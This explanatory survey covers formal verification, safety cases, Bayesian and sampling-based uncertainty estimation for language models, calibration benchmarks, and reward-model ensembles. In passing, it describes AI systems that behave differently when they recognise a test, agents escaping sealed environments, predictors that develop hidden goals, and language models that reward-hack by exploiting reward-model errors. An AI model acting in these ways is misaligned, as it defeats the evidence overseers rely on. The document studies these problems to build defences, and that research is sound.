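AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of research mathematics. Dickson predicted that AI would be good at proving things but would not help much with modelling and specification until much later. The first half of that prediction has held up well, and writing proofs is becoming a much smaller obstacle to formal verification.

Mathematicians usually give an AI system a statement that they have already made precise. For software, someone has to write that statement, and it is easy to leave something out. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a perfect prover would accept that program. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Nobody knows the full list of requirements for harmless advice.

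According to Ammann's 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write and check them, for instance by showing a surprising case that a draft would allow. AI can also propose specifications or find situations in which two drafts conflict, but someone still has to decide which draft is right.

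Better provers also can't prove that a model resists every prompt if a jailbreak exists, and attackers keep finding jailbreaks. Gross and colleagues' results suggest that even a true statement about a large network may have no proof short enough to write down.

### Safety cases

OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model is very unlikely to help anyone make a chemical weapon". The developer divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In this example, the smaller claims might be that the model refuses most such requests and that a classifier catches most of the rest. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step.

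A safety case, unlike a theorem, can use terms such as "help" without defining them mathematically, because people judge whether the evidence supports the claim. It can also include numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. At 95% confidence, the upper limit would be about three failures per million miles. Both figures assume that conditions stay the same, but other drivers might become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

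Combining safeguards requires another assumption, that their failures are independent. If so, a model and a classifier that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000. A disguise that fools both could make the true rate close to one in 100. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry that a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would undermine any evidence from testing. They want safety cases to provide quantitative guarantees, using theory as well as experiments.

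If a safety argument relies on an agent being unable to leave a sealed test environment, a machine-checked proof about the software that seals it would be stronger evidence than a long series of failed escape attempts. The developer would still have to show that the real machine runs that software and that nobody has connected it to the internet by mistake.

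## Bayesian uncertainty over network weights

Bayesian uncertainty estimation aims to attach a trustworthy probability to each answer so that people know which ones to check. This is a more modest goal than ruling out failure for every input in a set, as certificates and proofs are meant to do.

### Bayes' rule and the predictive average

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each setting of a network's weights:

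p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

- θ is a setting of the weights, and D is the training data.
- p(θ), the prior, is the probability of that setting before any data. Most researchers use a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight.
- p(D | θ), the likelihood, is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the correct labels in the training data.
- p(D) is the average likelihood over all settings, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
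- p(θ | D) is the posterior.

To predict the label y of a new input x, the method averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = average, over θ drawn from p(θ | D), of p(y | x, θ)

Nobody can compute p(D) exactly for a useful network. Even if each weight could take only two values, the sum for a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 weights would have about 10^3,913 terms. Researchers therefore try to sample a manageable number of networks from the posterior, or from an approximation of it, and average their predictions.

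### An example with two networks

Suppose the posterior contains only two equally probable networks, A and B. The table shows the probability each assigns to "cat" for two pictures.

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar animal | 99% | 1% | 50% |

The networks' average prediction is the same in both cases, but the reasons differ. Both networks find the blurred photograph ambiguous, and more training data would not help because the picture lacks the necessary detail. The networks confidently contradict each other about the unfamiliar animal, so the training data did not settle how to classify such animals. More examples would rule out one of the networks. This disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty that someone with only network A would miss, because they would see only an answer with 99% confidence.

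Entropy measures the uncertainty in a prediction, here in bits. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the blurred photograph and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits for the unfamiliar animal.

Agreement among the probable networks is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the training data contain a systematic error, all the networks may have learned it, and they will then agree on a wrong answer.

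### Five approximations

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the method in common use that most faithfully represents the posterior. It treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle in a landscape, where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint. After enough repetitions, the accepted positions are a sample from the posterior. Each step needs a gradient computed on the whole training set, so HMC requires an enormous amount of computation. Variants that compute the gradient on small batches of data need less computation, but they bias the sample. No test can confirm that HMC or these variants have reached every region with substantial posterior probability.

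Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. Training adjusts the mean and spread of each normal distribution to fit the data while keeping it close to the prior. Each weight then needs two stored values instead of one. The main flaw is that the simpler distribution usually covers only one peak of the posterior and leaves out how the weights depend on one another.

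The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the weights of a network after ordinary training. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, put the extra computation at the equivalent of a few passes through the training data. However, the distribution describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, and it can change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's predictions the same.

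Dropout is a standard training technique that switches off random units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training, so the network gives slightly different answers each time it runs on the same input, and uses the spread of those answers to estimate uncertainty. This needs no extra training, only several runs per input. But the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the designer picks, and at a fixed rate it does not necessarily shrink with more data.

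A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained separately from a different random start. Training and running ten networks takes ten times as much compute as one. The ensemble contains only the solutions that training happens to reach, and it weights them equally. It is therefore a true approximation of the posterior only in special cases, but it has been hard to outperform.

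### The most expensive test

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used HMC to find out what the other methods were approximating. They ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips, a scale that nobody would consider for a product. Their main models were a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10 and a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

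*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* ran three separate chains on CIFAR-10, each of which produced 240 usable samples after the first 50 were discarded. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, and every step went through all 40,960 training images. The experiment took about 60 million passes through the data, while ordinary training takes perhaps a few hundred.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on versions damaged by noise, blur and other corruptions. The last column shows how often each method's answer on ordinary images matched HMC's. HMC's own figure in that column compares one chain with the other two.

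| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% | 94.01% |
| One ordinary network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 85.48% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49% | 76.99% | 91.52% |
| Variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% | 88.75% |
| Sampling with small batches | 89.32% | 78.80% | 91.54% |

On ordinary images, averaging over the posterior clearly outperformed a single network. Deep ensembles, which many researchers had considered non-Bayesian, came closer to HMC than variational inference did. All the accuracies were low by the standards of the time, partly because Izmailov and colleagues didn't enlarge the training set with the usual random crops and flips, which are hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule.

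On corrupted images, HMC surprisingly did no better than one ordinary network and about 6 percentage points worse than the ensemble. Researchers had promoted Bayesian methods for exactly this situation, where inputs differ from the training data. HMC was also only moderately good at recognising when pictures came from a different dataset. For photographs of house numbers, it scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a specialised non-Bayesian detector scored 0.99.

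Critics later objected that the experiment never sampled the true posterior. The evidence comes from the paper's own checks, which compare the variation between chains with the variation within each. The chains agreed well on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 but disagreed on some of the weights, so they were exploring different parts of weight space. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and the critics suspect that the chains spent too little time in the broad regions that hold most of its probability. They expect networks from those regions to cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

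Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged that the weights mixed imperfectly and that nobody can guarantee convergence, but they argued that predictions are what matter. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) also found that a chain can give accurate predictions without converging.

The objection is plausible, but a better sampler might still have done poorly on corrupted images. The posterior may keep the prior's random values for weights that have no effect on the network's output for clean training images, and those weights might then affect its output for corrupted ones. Either way, sampling on 512 chips did not establish what the posterior of a small image classifier looks like.

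### Ten copies of a language model

Deep ensembles are the simplest of these methods to apply to a language model, but they need much more memory than a single model. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and an ensemble of ten such models takes 160 GB. One model fits comfortably on a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, but the ensemble needs at least three chips because its parameters alone would fill two.

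Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a 500-token reply takes about 8 trillion operations with one 8-billion-parameter model and 80 trillion with the ensemble of ten. At each step, the system averages the ten models' probabilities, picks one token and passes it to every model so that they all process the same text. Each model also stores its own calculations for the conversation so far. The ensemble therefore adds 900% to the computation needed to run one model, compared with less than 25% for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers.

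Training is an even bigger obstacle at the frontier. If one leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, training ten from separate random starts could cost billions. A developer could instead fine-tune a single pretrained model ten times, but the copies would all inherit the same mistakes from pretraining and would probably agree on them.

### Whether scale is still the obstacle

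Supporters of Bayesian methods disagree about how serious the computing problem is. Papamarkou and 24 colleagues call adoption "sluggish" in both research and applications, and say scalability is the main obstacle. They think language models badly need the method. In one example, Bing Chat misidentified sulfuric acid, written in a standard chemical notation, as osmium tetroxide, and gave its confidence as 100%. But they accept that uncertainty estimates should take no more computation than ordinary predictions, because otherwise a developer might do better to use the extra computation on a more accurate model.

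Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that this problem is largely solved for training. (Rügamer also signed the 2024 paper.) They say sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as the optimisation that precedes it, but now takes about the same time because each chain starts at an already trained network instead of a random point. In one small test, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain.

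They acknowledge that current uses involve only millions of parameters, and propose that researchers focus on mid-sized networks. The table lists the main results they collected from other work. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so values closer to zero are better.

| Network | Parameters sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
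| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 90% (deep ensemble) | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log score | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Calibration error | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text (1 is perfect) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 (ordinary training) | 4.40 |

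The Llama 3 result comes closest to testing a frontier model, but it covers less than 3% of the weights. Sampling those weights made the model much better at detecting unfamiliar text but slightly worse at predicting English, so a developer would have to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

More efficient sampling also does little to reduce the computation needed to use the model, because every sampled network has to run on every input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can make predictions take up to 1,000 times as much computation, even when the networks run in parallel. They want researchers to compress a large set of samples into a few networks that behave similarly, and describe this as the main bottleneck once sampling is efficient.

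Critics say that nobody could store several copies of GPT-5. Proponents reply that any organisation able to train such a model can afford the storage. This is probably true, since disk space is cheap, but the developer would also need enough chips to run all the copies for every user.

### Bayesian fine-tuning

One compromise is to treat only a small added part of the model as uncertain. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with fewer resources, freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. If W is a frozen matrix, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, W has 16.8 million weights and the correction has 65,536.

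*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the Laplace approximation to these corrections. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, gives the formula for the spread around the trained values:

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F measures how sharply the training data constrain each direction in weight space, and λ is the strength of the prior. For a single weight with λ = 1 and F = 99, the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If the data don't constrain the weight at all, F is 0 and the standard deviation stays at its prior value of 1. The method uses a linear approximation to convert this spread into a spread over the model's output scores, then draws many sets of scores and averages the resulting probabilities. This avoids running many copies of the full model.

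*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares several such methods on Llama 2 7B by their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Its own method had an average error of 5.0 percentage points. The Laplace version had an average error of 4.8 points but was 1.8 points less accurate. In one comparison with ordinary LoRA, both models were 80.0% accurate, and the Bayesian one reduced the calibration error from 11.26 to 5.26 points. Where ordinary LoRA was better calibrated, the reduction was smaller, for example from 4.30 to 3.30 points.

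These are useful improvements with moderate overhead, but they apply only to what the model learns during fine-tuning. The method treats billions of frozen weights as certain, including any false information stored in them. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* argues that the benefit of a Bayesian approach to pretraining is unclear because the datasets are so large and the resulting models are already so well calibrated.

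The safety documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described earlier don't mention a posterior over weights, so this method also counts as absent from frontier models.

### What a posterior would tell a user

Even an exact posterior that took no compute to obtain might not give users the information they want. Its probabilities depend on a prior, and nobody has beliefs about what value any particular weight should take. Papamarkou and colleagues describe weight space as too complex and unintelligible for people to express knowledge in it. The choice of prior made little difference to accuracy when Izmailov and colleagues tried three families of prior on film reviews. Accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%, and they concluded that a network's design matters more than the prior over its weights. But a user who reads "80% likely" still can't know what assumptions about the world went into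 that number.

Another problem with language is that one answer can be phrased in many ways. Suppose one sampled model always answers a question with "Paris" and another always answers "It's Paris". Their disagreement, measured over the text, is one bit, although they agree on the fact. A system would have to group replies by meaning before comparing them, which some methods that don't use a posterior also do. Sommer and Rügamer concede that the benefits for open-ended writing are still unclear. They see more promise in using language models as classifiers, for example to sort patients by urgency.

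A language model's likelihood also measures how well the model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. If most web pages repeat a myth, more data will concentrate the posterior on weights that predict the myth. The model can be perfectly calibrated about what people write and still mislead someone who wants to know what is true. Later training with reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead of fitting a dataset, so it has no obvious likelihood to put into Bayes' rule.

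### A posterior over theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Bayesian idea but proposes a guardrail based on a posterior over possible theories of how the world works, rather than over network weights. Before an AI agent acts, each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if a sufficiently plausible theory gives too high a probability of harm.

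They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote fails if that member is outvoted. Following the most pessimistic member is safe but may block everything, so the guardrail excludes theories that the data have made very improbable. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it.

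Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 10% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The average risk is 6.2%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail drops theory C, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%, and uses theory B's figure of 10%. With α = 0.05, theory C just qualifies, and the guardrail's figure rises to 60%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped. As long as the true theory is not dropped, the guardrail's figure is never lower than the true risk.

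The test used a simple game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion. The rewards could follow any of 1,024 rules, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With a large α, it allowed many fatal actions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

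Even in this game, the guarantee requires extreme caution, since with equal prior probabilities and δ = 5%, α would have to be below about 0.00005. In the real world, nobody can list the theories, and the proof assumes that the true one is among them. Bengio and colleagues say that estimating the posterior efficiently is an open problem. They also warn that if a neural network estimates it, the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors, which is the same problem as with adversarial examples.

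### LawZero's predictor

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop this approach. Its current design is called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a single neural network that learns to approximate a posterior over statements in ordinary language. The network has one setting of the weights, and it estimates how probable a statement is given all the evidence in the training data.

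The design addresses myths by converting most source texts into records of who said what, so the training data contain "this website claimed X" instead of "X". The truth of X becomes a hidden variable that the network has to estimate, because it helps explain why people made the claim. The network could then learn that a myth is popular but probably false.

A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted log-odds of harm from answering exceed those from staying silent by more than a set threshold. For example, if the predicted chance of harm is 1 in 100 with the answer and 1 in 1,000 with silence, the difference in log-odds is about 2.3.

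The main theorem concerns the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. They have not measured either number, and the inequality offers little reassurance until someone can estimate both.

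The theorem also measures safety against the ideal posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the training data give no reason to expect. It doesn't cover prompt injection or agents built on top of the predictor either. The paper states requirements for converting texts into records of claims but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

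In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. Critics doubt that the approach is technically sound and fear that it will arrive too late because frontier models are improving so quickly.

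## Estimating a language model's confidence without a posterior

LawZero's predictor is still in development, but simpler methods already exist for estimating whether a language model's answer is right. They work with one trained model and don't need a posterior over its weights.

### Calibration error

The most common test of such estimates is expected calibration error, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

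ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / n) × | confidence_b − accuracy_b |

Here n is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. The table gives an invented example with 100 answers.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 70% to 90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% to 100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

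The calibration error is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 percentage points.

A model can have a low calibration error and still give useless confidence scores. If it is right 70% of the time and assigns every answer 70% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but the scores don't help identify the wrong answers. Errors can also cancel within a confidence bin. Suppose half the answers in the top bin have 91% confidence and are all right, while the other half have 99% confidence and are right 90% of the time. Confidence and accuracy both average 95%, so the bin's measured error is zero, even though the more confident answers are less reliable.

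Researchers therefore also report AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and it depends on both calibration and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

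### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token such as "B", so its probability can be used directly. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time where its average probability was 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

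Longer answers are harder to score by token probability. A ten-token answer in which every token has a probability of 90% has a total probability of only 35%, and much of the remaining 65% may belong to other wordings of the same fact. Some developers also don't let outsiders see token probabilities.

Another option is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer, which works with any chatbot. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) introduced a variant called P(True), which involves showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is true or false, and using the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence.

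The third measure is agreement among repeated answers. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) collect many answers to a question and have a second language model reduce each to a short standard form, so that different wordings of one answer count as the same. The confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one.

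Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes that judgement. They then compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = − sum over meanings c of P(c) × log P(c)

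The full version calculates P(c) from token probabilities. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of sampled answers in each group.

Suppose a model answers a question about a singer's birthplace ten times. Six answers mean Lisbon, three mean Porto and one means Madrid. In bits, the semantic entropy is

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30.

If all ten answers meant Lisbon, the semantic entropy would be zero. If all ten were worded differently and the system ignored their meanings, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. Semantic entropy can also change while agreement stays the same. If six answers meant Lisbon and the other four named four different cities, agreement would still be 60%, but the semantic entropy would rise to 1.77 bits.

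Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets, using ten samples per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap might be smaller for a frontier model.

The grouping can be too strict. In one case it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made the estimated uncertainty too high when there was hardly any. Long replies need extra steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

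Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped to develop Monte Carlo dropout, and the paper presents semantic entropy as an adaptation of classical probabilistic methods. But all ten answers come from the same weights, so they show how widely one model's answers vary, whereas a deep ensemble shows how much separately trained models disagree. Sampling ten short answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, plus the computation needed to compare them, but it requires no extra copies of the model in memory.

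### How training changes calibration

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the prompt labeled the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration noticeably worse. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained to do this on trivia could partly do it on mathematics and code, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

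OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU to compare GPT-4's calibration before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and fine-tuning made it significantly less so.

The likely reason is that pretraining penalises poor calibration and later training mostly does not. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it could lower its pretraining loss by giving those answers less probability, and that pretraining usually makes improvements this easy. In reinforcement learning, the reward may not depend on the probabilities.

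The theory implies good calibration only when a model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. A model can plausibly do this when asked to name a capital city, but not when the answer depends on steps of a long calculation that it hasn't yet generated. In tests on several model families with up to 70 billion parameters, only pretrained models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning and instruction training by reinforcement learning each disrupted calibration. Frontier assistants use both, so there is little theoretical reason to expect their answers to be well calibrated.

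Some of the damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback were fairly well calibrated on several tests after a temperature adjustment, which divides all the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two options and a constant of 2, for example, a probability of 99% becomes 91%. The adjustment doesn't change which option ranks highest, so it can correct general overconfidence but not wrong answers.

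### How current models score

Most recent tests of frontier models require the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

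Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103 each. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on its reasoning setting. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. However, the score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right while the volunteer got about 70%. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer about 0.21. The volunteer beat that baseline by far more, and so was probably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although one person is a very small sample.

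Models do much worse at predicting success on hard research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were unclear, badly worded or already solved. The model then settled nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs.

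| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60% to 69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70% to 79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80% to 89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% to 99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The average stated chance of success was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%, a calibration error of 51.3 percentage points. This probably overstates the miscalibration, because the problems were chosen for their high estimates, and any list chosen that way will include many estimates that are too high.

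The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a confidence of at least 75%, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the scores to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

A model's stated confidence can fail even to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could judge a writer's age from a text. For five of the six models, stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy or fell as accuracy rose. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that question-answering agents routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers scores in that range, while Claude Fable 5's scores were more spread out.

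### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers also measure how often a model declines to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but ranked 15th on a measure of how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

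*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that language models guess when unsure partly because of how researchers score tests. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while abstaining is worth zero. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore tends to produce one that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

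They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right is then worth 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

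This would remove the reward for reckless guessing, but abstaining at the right times still requires a good estimate of p. Based on its own forecasts, Sol Ultra would have attempted all 87 conjectures at t = 0.5. If it had lost a point for each failure, its final score would have been −69.

### Errors that a model repeats

The most serious weakness of these measures is that they can miss an error the model makes every time. If all ten sampled answers repeat the same myth, agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with the random choice of tokens, and not misconceptions from the training data or systematic faults in reasoning.

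Two examples from Kalai and colleagues show the difference. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, so a check for agreement would have flagged them. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. With only two distinct answers, the semantic entropy is at most one bit, which is less than in the birthplace example, where the most common answer might well be right.

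Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage may not help, because the same false information can affect both the answer and the stated confidence. A web search or a calculation can catch the error because it brings in evidence from outside the model.

Disagreement between samples can also wrongly suggest low confidence. If someone asks a model to name a French river, ten samples might include five different rivers, all correct.

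### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles have had more success with reward models, the networks that predict people's preferences. A reward model is accurate mainly on replies like those in its training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including replies that the reward model overrates. As a result, the score keeps rising while the replies get worse, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

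Like classifiers, reward models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and differ on unfamiliar ones. If the language model has found a mistake in one reward model, the others may not share it, so their scores may differ.

Suppose five reward models all give reply A a score of 2, while reply B gets 6 from the first model and 1 from each of the others. Training with the first model alone would favour B. Both replies have a mean score of 2, but the standard deviation is 0 for A and 2 for B. If the system subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, A scores 2 and B scores 0.

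Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five networks from different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more as reinforcement learning continued, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

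In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of a Reddit post, and either one reward model or five together picked the best. A larger reward model then compared that summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. The five separately pretrained models are the most expensive to build.

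Even separately pretrained reward models made some of the same mistakes. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, it wrote roughly 50% of its replies as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length under one kind of reward and lost their numbers under another. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so disagreement between the models could not be used to detect them.

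*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that save memory by sharing one large network and varying only the final layer or a small LoRA correction. But all the members inherit the same pretraining, which limited the lower-compute ensembles in the Google study.

WARM, a 2024 method whose name stands for weight averaged reward models, needs even less computation to run. It fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained network and averages their weights:

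θ_average = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_M) / M

The result is a single network. If its score were a linear function of the weights, that score would equal the average score of the M models. Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, but fine-tuned copies of one network usually differ little enough for this to be a reasonable approximation. The developer still has to fine-tune M models, but runs only one during reinforcement learning.

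But averaging the weights leaves only one network, so the developer loses the warning signal that comes from differences between networks' predictions. Averaging also generally fails for networks pretrained from separate random starts, which formed the most effective ensembles in the Google study, because the same feature can end up in different units.

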